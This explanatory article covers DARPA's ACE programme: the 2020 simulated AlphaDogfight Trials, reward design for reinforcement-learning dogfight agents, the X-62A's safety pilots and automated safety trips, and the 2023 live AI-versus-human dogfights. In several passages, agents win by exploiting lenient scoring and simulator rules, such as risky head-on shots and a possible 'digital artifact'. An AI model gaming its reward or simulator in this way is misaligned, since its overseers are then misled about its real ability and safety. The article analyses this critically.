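# The 2023 DARPA dogfight between an AI-flown X-62A and a crewed F-16

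## What was DARPA testing, and with what aircraft?

In September 2023, a jet fighter flown by artificial intelligence (AI) fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot over Edwards Air Force Base in California. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced the flights in April 2024 but withheld the score. Some people still got the impression that the AI had won, an easy mistake to make from a headline such as Army Recognition's *DARPA Reveals First AI-Piloted X-62A Successfully Dogfights Human* (2024).

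DARPA ran the tests under its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The AI flew the X-62A, a test aircraft converted from a two-seat F-16. DARPA's announcement, *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), presents the tests as the first flights to set an AI-flown F-16 against a human-flown one within visual range, close enough for pilots to see each other. People often confuse them with an earlier ACE event, a 2020 simulator contest in which an AI beat a human pilot 5–0.

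### Dogfights and how pilots score them

A dogfight is a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. Each pilot tries to reach a position from which to shoot, and to keep the other from reaching one. An Air Force training manual for F-16 pilots, *MCH 11-F16 Vol 5* (1996), describes that position with three quantities. Range is the distance between the aircraft. Aspect angle is the attacker's position relative to the target's tail, from zero (directly behind) to 180 degrees (directly in front). Angle-off is the difference between the two headings. A pilot who is close behind an opponent and pointing the same way can shoot with little risk of return fire.

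A pilot gets there mostly by turning. The attacker has to point the nose ahead of the target to shoot it with the gun, or within about 30 degrees of it to use the heat-seeking AIM-9 missile. According to the manual, turn rate (how fast the nose swings round) matters more than how tight the circle is. An F-16 turns best between roughly 330 and 440 knots, but turning hard slows it down, so a pilot who pulls too hard for too long gains a few degrees at first and then turns worse.

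Pilots do not fire weapons in practice dogfights. Under the U.S. Air Force's training rules in *AFMAN11-214* (2022), nearly all pilots simulate gunfire with an empty or disabled gun, and they carry live missiles only in exceptional cases such as weapons tests. A "kill" is therefore a judgement that the target was inside the weapons engagement zone, the region of range and angle in which a shot counts as possible. A more generous definition of that zone produces more kills from the same flying.

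The training rules also cut fights short, so a good practice fight can end without a kill. In unrestricted manoeuvring, pilots stay at least 5,000 feet above the ground, and most fighters must keep 500 feet apart. An attacker must break off a gun attack from in front of the target (more than 135 degrees of aspect) once the range drops below 9,000 feet. A radio call of "knock-it-off" stops everything when a dangerous situation develops, and "terminate" ends a fight when, for instance, the pilots have met the goals of the lesson or reached a limit.

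A tally of wins also means little without knowing the starting positions. In a defensive set-up, the pilot begins with the opponent behind and already close to a shot. An offensive set-up reverses the roles. In a neutral set-up, neither side has the advantage, and the two aircraft typically meet nose to nose, which pilots call a high-aspect fight. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a lesson of defensive set-ups labelled "9K, 6K, and 3K", for the separation in thousands of feet, and says that if both pilots fly perfectly, the defender dies. The defender's job is to make the attack harder and hope the attacker makes an error.

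### Why DARPA chose the dogfight

DARPA launched ACE in May 2019. Its launch statement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), describes the programme as more about giving pilots confidence that automation could handle a high-end fight than about dogfighting itself, which DARPA expected to be rare in future. The agency wanted pilots to become more like mission commanders, each directing several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. Under the arrangement described on DARPA's *ACE* web page, a human may set the strategy and choose targets and weapons, while the software does the manoeuvring. DARPA made trust the programme's stated aim because this arrangement fails if the human keeps checking the manoeuvring.

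Dogfighting was a practical test because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. New fighter pilots learn it early, so instructors already know how to judge it. It is also easier than its reputation suggests. At an event that WorkScoop covered, Lt. Col. Dan Javorsek, then ACE's manager, called it "a pretty simple problem to solve" and contrasted that with the media's treatment of it as a summit of human creativity. DARPA deliberately chose a tractable problem, so success at it should be interpreted in that light.

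The plan had three phases: simulation, then small uncrewed aircraft, then full-size jets in 2023. DARPA (2020) divided the work into four technical areas:

- Five organisations (Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI) wrote the dogfighting software, first for one aircraft against one and later for two against one and two against two.
- SoarTech worked on measuring pilots' trust and on the displays and controls through which pilots and software would communicate.
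- Dynetics and Lockheed Martin studied how well the software would scale to larger battles.
- Calspan, a flight-research company, was to supply full-size L-39 jet trainers, with a human safety pilot on board.

The 2020 simulator contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, came before all this as a way of reducing risk.

DARPA skipped the small aircraft it had planned to use and went straight from simulation to the X-62A, whose first ACE flights took place in December 2022. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE by then, said this saved "a year or more", according to SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

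ACE also tested whether pilots trusted the AI to fight while they attended to wider battle-management tasks, SpaceWar reported. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, ACE's technical adviser on trust, describes an experiment in which a test pilot rode in the back seat of an L-29 jet trainer while another pilot, playing the part of the AI, flew combat manoeuvres. Cockpit sensors recorded the passenger's physiological responses. In January 2023 the Test Pilot School added a simulator event, with follow-on flights in the X-62A planned for later that year.

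DARPA spoke of calibrating trust as well as increasing it. Calibration matters because a pilot who trusts a bad system is worse off than one who doesn't. The L-29 method addresses only part of this, since bodily responses are indirect evidence of trust. With a human playing the AI, those responses show how pilots react to giving up the controls, but not whether a particular program deserves their trust.

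### The X-62A

The only X-62A is an F-16D, the two-seat version of the fighter, that General Dynamics and Calspan converted. It first flew in its new form in 1992. Its other name, VISTA, stands for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School operates it with support from Calspan and Lockheed Martin. For most of its life it was a teaching aid. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *X62A Vista*, almost a thousand students and staff have used it for work such as practicing how to test aircraft with dangerously poor handling.

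It can give them that practice because it imitates other aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* describes a simulation system linked to a second control stick. When the pilot moves that stick, computers calculate how the imitated aircraft would respond, and the system moves the X-62A's own control surfaces to reproduce that response.

The X-62A can be made to handle badly on purpose, so it needs a dependable way back to normal, and much the same safeguards suit software that nobody trusts yet. *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, a set of USAF Test Pilot School slides from before the jet's recent upgrade, lists a pilot disengage and automatic monitors. It also gives flight limits of +6.8 and −2.44 g while the simulation was running, slightly tighter than an ordinary F-16's.

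The team completed the upgrade in 2022, allowing the aircraft to run such software. Calspan updated the simulation system, and Lockheed Martin added a Model Following Algorithm and the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS). The Air Force had already changed the aircraft's designation from NF-16D to X-62A in June 2021.

SACS connects a guest program to the aircraft. It supplies the program with data on what the jet is doing, and converts the program's commands into a form that the lower layers of the control system can use. For example, when Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested their software on the jet (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026), it commanded a certain g-load, SACS converted that into a pitch rate, and the lower layers calculated how far to move the elevator and other surfaces.

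ACE's programs commanded stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does, according to Search (2025) in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*. The flight computer still interpreted those commands, as it does a human pilot's stick movements in an F-16. The F-16's designers made the airframe less than naturally stable to improve its agility, and the computer makes the corrections that keep it flyable.

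Safety pilots rode in the X-62A and could disengage the AI independently, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Kohler says machine learning had historically been off limits in this kind of flying partly for lack of such independent control. When Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A in May 2024, the safety pilot sat behind him, and neither touched the controls during the test flight, according to Hatch and Kozaitis in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

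### How a program learns to dogfight

The jet was flown by programs called agents, which read the state of the fight and issue flight commands. Several companies built competing agents. Agents are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail one such agent, Lockheed Martin's entry in the 2020 contest, which finished second.

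Fifty times per simulated second, the simulator gives the agent a list of numbers describing its own position, speed, attitude, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining "health". These values have no sensor noise. (Search notes that the agent on the real X-62A also received the adversary's data directly and did not have to find the other aircraft with sensors.) The agent outputs settings for aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward by a fiftieth of a second and returns a new list and a reward.

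Early on, the commands are little better than random. The training procedure keeps adjusting the agent's neural network so that commands which led to more reward become more likely. Leaving aside a term that encourages experiment, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. At fifty steps a second that discount bites quickly: a reward two seconds away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

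In the contest, reward came from damage. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent lay between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone extending from the agent's nose. At a distance of $d$ feet within that zone, the damage per second was

$$\frac{3000-d}{2500}$$

which falls from 1 at the near edge to 0 at the far edge. No bullet flies and no trigger matters; holding the geometry is the shot.

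A beginner almost never gets into such a narrow zone, so it may never see a reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues solved this with reward shaping, which adds rewards for steps in the right direction. Their agent gained points for pointing at the opponent from behind and for closing in from there. It lost points for letting the opponent line up a shot, for flying too low, and for getting so close that it was likely to overshoot. Fighter pilots helped to design some of these rewards. Much of the human judgement goes into choosing the rewards, and this choice affects safety. If the designers leave a training rule out of both the reward and the simulator, nothing in training teaches the agent to follow it.

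This training has to happen in a simulator because an agent learning by trial and error must fight, and lose, far more often than any air force could with real aircraft. A single training run involved tens of thousands of engagements. Parts of the agent trained for up to a month on a machine that could run 21 copies of the simulation at once.

However, the agent has only flown a simulated aeroplane, and small differences can matter. When Pope and colleagues moved their agent to a different type of graphics chip, its outputs changed by about one part in a million. Those changes compounded over a fight and sometimes turned a win into a loss. They fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. The differences between a simulated F-16 and a real one are harder to eliminate.

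### Rule-based automation

Aircraft have flown themselves, in a limited sense, since the first autopilot in 1912. The automation in service follows rules that engineers wrote. For example, automatic ground-collision avoidance, as Singletary and colleagues describe it, monitors the terrain and the aircraft's path, and when it predicts a crash it rolls the wings level and pulls up. An engineer can identify the condition that triggers the system and the manoeuvre that follows.

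*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes the traditional way to program simulated opponents, which is to interview experts, turn their knowledge into a conceptual model, and code it as a decision tree or similar structure. The work is slow, knowledge gets lost between the steps, and pilots who train against the result find it predictable. Reinforcement learning avoids much of that work, but the finished network contains no readable rules such as "if the opponent does this, do that", so testers have to find out what it will do largely by trying it. Pope and colleagues attribute the absence of learned software from working autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems to the distrust this causes.

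One aircraft can also combine the two approaches, with a conventional safety system supervising a pilot or an AI agent. Singletary and colleagues tried a version of this on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software repeatedly checks whether a pre-planned escape manoeuvre would still keep the jet within its limits, and blends more of that manoeuvre into the commands as the margin shrinks. In one test the pilot tried to break through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the software held the jet between them while leaving the pilot partial control throughout. A human was flying in all of these tests, though the designers intend the software to supervise AI pilots too.

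## What did the AI win in the 2020 simulation?

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a tournament between programs that ended with a match against a human pilot. DARPA wanted to attract AI developers to ACE and to find out whether a program could learn basic dogfighting. It chose eight teams (DARPA, 2019): Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, physicsAI, Aurora Flight Sciences, SoarTech, EpiSci, Perspecta Labs and the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI). DARPA offered no prize money. Heron, which won, had about 30 employees.

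### The tournament

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator, ran the events and wrote practice opponents for the teams. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe four of them, from easiest to hardest:

- "Zombie" flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile.
- "Rosie" made small, timed changes of altitude and speed.
- "BUD FSM" recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response, as a stand-in for a novice pilot.
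- "AlphaMav0" learned by fighting earlier versions of itself, as a stand-in for an expert.

The first trial took place on 19–21 November 2019, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020), although the agency's later announcement of the result puts it in October. The teams' agents flew simulated F-15s. Many hit the ground, and others "would just forget about the bad guy altogether", Javorsek said in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot in a simulated fighter jet*. By the second trial, on 28–30 January 2020, the teams had switched to F-16s and the better agents' flying looked like dogfighting.

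The pandemic delayed the finals from April to August and moved them online, which may have affected who won. Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the company had a big lead in April, that its rivals then caught up, and that Heron might have lost a final held in June or July.

The finals ran from 18 to 20 August. On the first day, all eight teams fought five APL opponents, as announced in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020). On the second day, they fought each other from starting positions that ranged from offensive to defensive. The top four advanced to knockout matches of 20 fights each, all from neutral starts. Lockheed Martin beat physicsAI by 13 kills to 2, Heron beat Aurora 17–2, and Heron beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final.

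### How the simulator scored a fight

The F-16s flew on JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves in response to its controls. Pope and colleagues consider it much more realistic than the simulators used in most similar research. Each agent received exact figures for both aircraft. A fight lasted up to 300 seconds, and each aircraft began with a stock of "health". An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, either because it took gun damage or because it dropped below 1,000 feet. If time ran out first, the fight was a draw.

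To be inside the gun's two-degree cone, a target has to be within about 52 feet of the line of aim at 3,000 feet, the far edge of the scoring zone, and within about 9 feet of it at 500 feet, the near edge.

An agent that holds its opponent in the cone at 1,000 feet does damage at a rate of (3,000 − 1,000) / 2,500 = 0.8 per second, so it does 0.4 of damage in half a second. At 2,500 feet the rate is only 0.2 per second, and the same damage takes two seconds.

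Now suppose that the two aircraft meet head-on, each at 400 knots. They close at about 1,350 feet per second and cross the whole scoring zone in 1.9 seconds. An agent that keeps its nose on the target throughout does this much damage:

$$\int_{500}^{3000}\frac{3000-d}{2500}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{1350}=\frac{1250}{1350}\approx 0.93$$

That is as much as it would do in 1.2 seconds from a steady position 1,000 feet behind. Pope and colleagues give no figure for starting health, so these numbers compare shots but don't show how many make a kill. The formula depends on distance alone, so a head-on shot does damage at the same rate as a shot from behind at the same range. A head-on shot is also available within seconds of a neutral start, whereas getting behind a good opponent can take most of the fight.

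The simulated gun was also easier to aim than a real one. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) describes it as essentially a laser beam. With a real gun, a pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target.

### Lockheed Martin's agent

Of the agents, Lockheed Martin's entry, PHANG-MAN, has the fullest public description. It consisted of three neural networks, called policies, and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. Each policy could fly a whole fight alone, and the three differed mainly in their rewards.

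The control-zone policy tried to settle behind the opponent, in a position that the opponent could not escape. Its main reward used two angles. One, $\theta$, measures how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent. The other, $\phi$, measures how far the agent is from being directly behind the opponent's tail. Dividing each by 180 degrees gives $\bar\theta$ and $\bar\phi$, which run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

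$$r=(\bar\theta-2)\,S(\bar\phi)-\bar\theta+1$$

Here $S$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the agent moves from behind the opponent to in front of it. Behind the opponent, $S$ is close to 0 and the reward is $1-\bar\theta$, which is highest when the agent points straight at the opponent. In front, $S$ is close to 1 and the reward is about −1 wherever the agent points. The reward therefore strongly encouraged the policy to get behind the opponent before aiming.

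For the other two policies, both shooters, the team replaced this reward with a penalty, $-\bar\theta^{4/9}$. The penalty does not depend on $\phi$, so the shooters learned to attack from any side, including head-on. The exponent makes the penalty rise steeply for small errors, so an agent pointing one degree off target already receives a tenth of the maximum. Both shooters also gained reward for holding the opponent in the gun zone and lost reward for being in the opponent's. The "aggressive" shooter earned more for close shots, and tended to take damaging shots that left it exposed. The "conservative" shooter earned the same at any range, and tended to keep a scoring position even if each shot did little damage.

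The team trained the selector last, with the other three networks frozen. The selector's reward closely resembled the contest's damage score, with smaller penalties for pointing away from the opponent and for flying too low. In sets of 100 test fights, the combined system that went to the finals won 65 and lost 16 against the aggressive shooter alone, and won 62 and lost 26 against the conservative shooter alone. The rest were draws.

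A training shortcut probably hurt the agent's performance. The team gave both aircraft ten times their normal health so that the agent would get more practice shooting inside the gun zone. Pope and colleagues suspect that this taught it to set up its next attack when it should have finished off a weakened opponent. In the final against Heron, it scored 7 percent more shots, but from further away, so they did less damage. It tended to break off inside 800 feet, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Many of the fights it lost ended with Heron's aircraft almost out of health too.

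### Heron's agent

Much less is public about Heron's agent, Falco, and most of it comes from interviews. Ben Bell, who co-led the project at Heron, said in a YouTube Q&A that the team intended to publish some training details later that year, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

Falco learned entirely by reinforcement learning. Darcey said Heron began with soft actor-critic, the training method Lockheed Martin used, but progress stalled. In about February or March 2020, the company switched to proximal policy optimisation, which limits how much each round of training can change the agent. The reward was simple and based mainly on the angle and distance to the target. Heron trained its agents in a league, where they fought one another and the winners advanced. Tech Monitor reported that the league had 100 agents.

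Darcey also said that Falco had 31 years of simulated flying time, but the other figures in the same interview, four billion steps of a tenth of a second each, come to about 13 years. Either total is far more practice than any human pilot gets.

Heron didn't teach Falco its best-known tactic, the head-on shot. Darcey attributed the tactic to the league, where agents became so good at ordinary dogfighting that many fights ended in draws. Agents that took a shot on the first pass won more often, so the league selected them. According to Aviation Today, Bell said Falco also changed its commands only about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to do so about fifty times. Bell thought this made its flying smoother and forced it to be sure of its line before attacking.

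Shield AI, a defence technology company, bought Heron the following year, according to Aviation Week's *AlphaDogfight Trials Winner Acquired By AI Company*. Both agents date from 2020 and are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### The five fights against Banger

The human pilot, known only by the call sign "Banger", belonged to the District of Columbia Air National Guard. Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The match consisted of five guns-only fights, all of which began from neutral positions at different altitudes.

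Falco won the first four fights quickly, mostly with shots at the merge, when the two aircraft meet and pass. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds. In the fifth fight, Banger changed tactics, turning away hard at up to 9 g and climbing or diving out of the plane of the agent's turn. Banger survived the early passes this way but lost the long turning fight that followed.

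Banger lasted longer in each round but never hit the other aircraft. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander who reviewed the match counted 15 valid gun attacks by the AI and none by Banger.

The fifth fight is the best evidence that Falco could do more than shoot head-on. Darcey pointed out that when Banger or Lockheed Martin's agent avoided the head-on pass, Falco could still get behind them in a conventional turning fight. Against a human, though, the evidence for this comes largely from that one fight.

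### How even was the match?

DARPA and its contractors made large claims for the result but attached caveats to most of them. DeMay and colleagues write that the trials showed AI agents could surpass human experts, but add that the agents had "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek praised the AI's "amazing dogfighting skill" but said it had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment". Darcey, who was blunter, brought up critics who thought the agent had a great advantage and that people had oversold the result. Darcey conceded the point ("absolutely it was") but said the aim had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

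Perfect information gave the agent an advantage, though APL tried to reduce it. APL designed the display in Banger's virtual-reality headset to match what the agent received. It showed the opponent's range and closing speed, pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view, and flashed red when Banger was taking hits. Banger still had to read all this while flying, whereas the agent received it as numbers. In a real fight, neither side would know so much about the other.

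The headset also caused problems. GTRI (2020) pointed out after the contest that pilots don't usually train in virtual reality, and Bell acknowledged that the format put Banger at a disadvantage. But the simulation spared Banger the physical strain of high-g turns. A real 9 g turn is exhausting, and pilots have to tense their legs and abdomen to stay conscious. The Navy commander recalled going home for a nap after holding 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge.

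Air Force training rules require pilots to break off a head-on gun attack at 9,000 feet, but the simulated gun only reached 3,000 feet. Every head-on shot that scored therefore came from an attack that a pilot following those rules would have ended more than a mile earlier. The Navy commander says that Navy training also prohibits such shots, so most pilots aren't used to taking them. Banger was facing a tactic that pilots rarely practise, as attacker or defender.

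The simulator made the tactic look safer than it is, though there is something to the reply that training rules don't apply in war, so an opponent that ignores them has found a real weakness. Pope and colleagues list only two ways to lose, gun damage and the 1,000-foot floor, and a collision is not one of them. A win also counted in full no matter how badly damaged the winner was. Bell said in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that Falco would take a 51 percent chance of a kill as it approached a neutral merge. That is sensible in a tournament, but an air force that fought this way would lose nearly as many aircraft as it shot down. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own survival.

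The simulator's safety rules were also looser than those for real flights. Its floor was 1,000 feet, against 5,000 feet in unrestricted practice fights, and it had no rule about keeping 500 feet apart. Lockheed Martin's agent did have a penalty for getting too close, but only the control-zone policy used it, and only when chasing from behind, to prevent overshooting. Nothing discouraged head-on near-collisions. The agents therefore learned to fly without the usual safety rules, and ACE's teams had to correct this omission before the dogfights with real jets.

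### What five wins can show

Even within the simulator, five fights are a small sample. If an agent wins each fight with probability $p$, and the fights are independent, it wins all five with probability $p^5$. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

$$p=0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.55$$

Falco's 5–0 score rules out only win rates below about 55 percent at 95 percent confidence (one-sided), because an agent that wins 55 percent of its fights would still win five in a row about one time in twenty. Falco would have needed 29 straight wins to show, at the same confidence level, that its true win rate was at least 90 percent. Its 16–4 win over Lockheed Martin's agent is slightly stronger evidence of superiority, despite the four losses, because it rules out win rates below about 60 percent.

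The fights against Banger were not independent either. The same pilot flew all five in one afternoon, wearing an unfamiliar headset, and learned about the opponent along the way. Anything that hurt Banger's performance would have affected every round. The match is therefore closer to one observation than to five as evidence about F-16 pilots in general. Breaking Defense reported that DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that other pilots could try to beat the AI.

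Other evidence makes luck unlikely. The count of 15 gun attacks to none suggests that the fights were not close. Lockheed Martin's agent also won 5–0 against a graduate of the same weapons course, Pope and colleagues report. But that agent lost 16–4 to Falco, so its equal score against a human makes Falco's look less special. Both agents may have been far better than the pilots, or the set-up may have favoured software.

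In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), Javorsek raised the possibility that the AI had been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. More fights in the same simulator could not have settled whether it had, because an agent that exploits a flaw in a simulator will keep winning there, however many pilots it fights.

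## What happened in the air in September 2023?

An agent that has learned to rely on a flaw in its simulator should do worse in a real jet, where the flaw does not exist. ACE's developers could first check for this in December 2022, nine months before their agents flew against a human opponent.

### The flights before September

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights in which AI flew the X-62A between 1 and 16 December. ACE shared them with an AFRL programme called Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO). ACE's agents flew the dogfights, while AACO's fought beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and missiles. Every opponent was simulated, so an agent that misjudged a pass could not collide with one.

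ACE's agents came from EpiSci, physicsAI, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and Shield AI, which by then owned Heron. In DARPA's February 2023 announcement of the flights, Hefron said the team varied the starting conditions and the simulated opponents, and gave the agents simulated weapons. He said the team had no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

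Much less is public about the second round of flights, which Defense News dates to April 2023. ACE also added a joint Air Force and MIT team, formed in 2022, that got a new type of neural network flying live in six months. Other ACE teams could take years to do this, according to Search.

The Defense Department counted 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 before the dogfights, which looks like a misunderstanding. If the department's total includes all 12 December flights, that leaves only nine for April and September combined. The total may not include all 12, because some of those flights were for AACO.

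### Two weeks against an F-16

In September, the X-62A flew against crewed F-16s for two weeks. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents. Students at the Test Pilot School played a large part in designing the tests. These included vertical manoeuvres and fights in which one aircraft started at a disadvantage.

The team began with defensive fights, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Officials describe this order as a way of building up safety, probably because of how the jets approach each other in each kind of fight. When the agent defends, the human pilot is behind it, can see it, and largely controls the distance between the jets. When the agent attacks, it controls how fast the gap closes. In a nose-to-nose pass, both aircraft close the gap at once, leaving very little time to correct a mistake by either one.

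Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said that in these passes the jets "got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". Defense News took 1,200 mph to be each jet's speed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote "Mach 2". The figure is much more likely to be the jets' combined closing speed, though this is an inference, since neither Karlen's statement nor the Air Force's release specifies which speed was meant.

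Karlen gave the figure for nose-to-nose passes, in which the two speeds add up. Two jets at 600 mph each, or about 520 knots, close at 1,200 mph. A single X-62A could barely go that fast: Edwards Air Force Base lists its top speed as 1,350 mph, and only 915 mph at sea level. It would also be a terrible speed for a dogfight. In a level turn, an aircraft's turn rate is

$$\omega=\frac{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}{v}$$

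where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $n$ is the load in g. At 6.8 g, the X-62A's simulation limit before its upgrade, a jet doing 400 knots turns at about 18 degrees per second, in a circle with a radius of 2,100 feet. At 1,200 mph, it manages about 7 degrees per second and the radius grows to 2.7 miles.

A closing speed of 1,200 mph is 1,760 feet per second, so the jets would cover 2,000 feet in

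$$\frac{2000}{1760}\approx 1.1\text{ seconds}$$

The jets would collide after that time only if they were pointing straight at each other, and pilots offset their paths to avoid this. Still, if the agent had turned the wrong way when the jets were 2,000 feet apart, a safety pilot who saw it would have had about a second to notice, decide and press the switch, and the jet would then have needed time to respond. At that distance, safety depended much more on the agent and the automatic protections than on the people in the cockpit.

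During the pass, the aircraft stayed much farther apart than the 500-foot minimum in the training rules. The pass was also less aggressive than those in the 2020 contest, in which a head-on attacker did the most damage by closing to 500 feet.

### Teaching the agents the rules

The 2020 agents had learned to fight without most of the safety rules that pilots follow. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Hefron said the earlier simulations also lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading it, and that the team added them before the live flights.

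The Defense Department divided what the agents had to learn into safety and ethical requirements. The safety requirements were to stay within the aircraft's flight limits and avoid the ground and other aircraft. The ethical requirements, in a narrow sense of the word, covered the training rules, weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire". Col. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said that trust in ACE ultimately meant compliance with well-codified norms, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). An agent had to achieve the aims of a fight while complying with those norms.

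Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the most detail on how a developer did this, though only for the company's own agents. The agents trained around the clock in a league, much as Heron's had in 2020, and fought millions of simulated dogfights per day. The company's criteria for a "knock-it-off" included going below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Both limits are double the usual minimums for unrestricted manoeuvring.

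Shield AI also set combat targets that an agent had to meet before live flight. It had to kill its opponent in more than 90 percent of the fights it started on the offensive, and be killed in fewer than 10 percent of those it started on the defensive. Engineers looked at how smoothly it flew, how efficiently it used g and how accurately it aimed. Safety and skill have to be tested together, because an agent that flies away from every fight will never break a separation rule. Meeting these targets doesn't show how an agent performed against the human pilots.

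Each Shield AI agent was checked in a detailed simulation, then on real aircraft hardware, and finally in supervised flight on the jet. Search describes a similar sequence for ACE's teams in general.

None of this proves that an agent will obey a rule, because a simulation can only sample the situations the agent might meet. The Defense Department acknowledged that the team was working "in advance of formal verification methods", which would provide mathematical proof. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Valpiani says neither civil nor military aviation has a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. The team therefore added "safety trips", code that guards against leaving the permitted flight envelope, hitting the ground or another aircraft, and using weapons when it shouldn't, with the safety pilots as the last resort.

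### New software almost every day

Engineers reprogrammed the agents nearly every day during the test windows, and by the end they had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. That figure reflects how fast the team worked, but it is a poor measure of how much the agents improved, because much of what an agent learns is stored as numbers in its neural network, and retraining can change all of those numbers without anyone editing a line of code.

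The engineers loaded new software from laptops beside the aircraft, sometimes while it was waiting to enter the runway. According to some reports, they also uploaded it in flight. Valpiani made a more limited claim, that in the air the team could "transition between multiple versions of the same AI agent" between fights. This suggests that the crew chose among versions already on board.

Valpiani called this a paradigm change for aviation software. The safety trips helped make it possible, because engineers can put a less proven agent in control if the trips protect the jet whatever the agent does. An AACO official told AFRL that the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, without safety or airworthiness problems.

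The drawback is that the campaign's safety record covers a series of agents and the system around them, with only a limited record for any single version.

### What differed from the simulator

Hefron told reporters in April 2024 that gaps remained between simulated and real-world tests. Shield AI describes an example from early flights, when pilots found its agent too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot, which made the fights difficult to fly in real aircraft. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied the agent's closing speed to its distance from the target. The engineers added this constraint to the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

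The gap looks manageable in that example because the pilots knew how a good gun attack should look and could correct the fault. But the agent had already passed the checks on the ground, and it took pilots in the air to recognise that something was wrong, so a fault that no pilot recognised would be harder to correct.

Valpiani also said the team had seen "some behaviors that are different than what we expect to see", and attributed this to the agents not being human. Defense One's report gives no examples, so it is unclear whether these were clever tactics, harmless oddities or something worse. Unfamiliar flying can raise the risk of a collision in a practice dogfight even when it breaks no rule, because each pilot avoids the other partly by anticipating what the other will do.

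### The safety record

The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to Kohler. Valpiani, whom The Debrief identifies as the speaker in DARPA's video, said there were "no violations of the training rules" in the campaign. This was an achievement for machine-learning software flying a full-size fighter near another crewed jet. Dogfighting is dangerous even for experienced pilots. Valpiani cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades.

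The record is too short to compare with that of human pilots. Hefron said the pilots had not needed to take over during the run-up either, so suppose that all 21 flights passed without a takeover, and treat them as independent. The highest takeover rate per flight that is still compatible with this, at 95 percent confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 0.13$$

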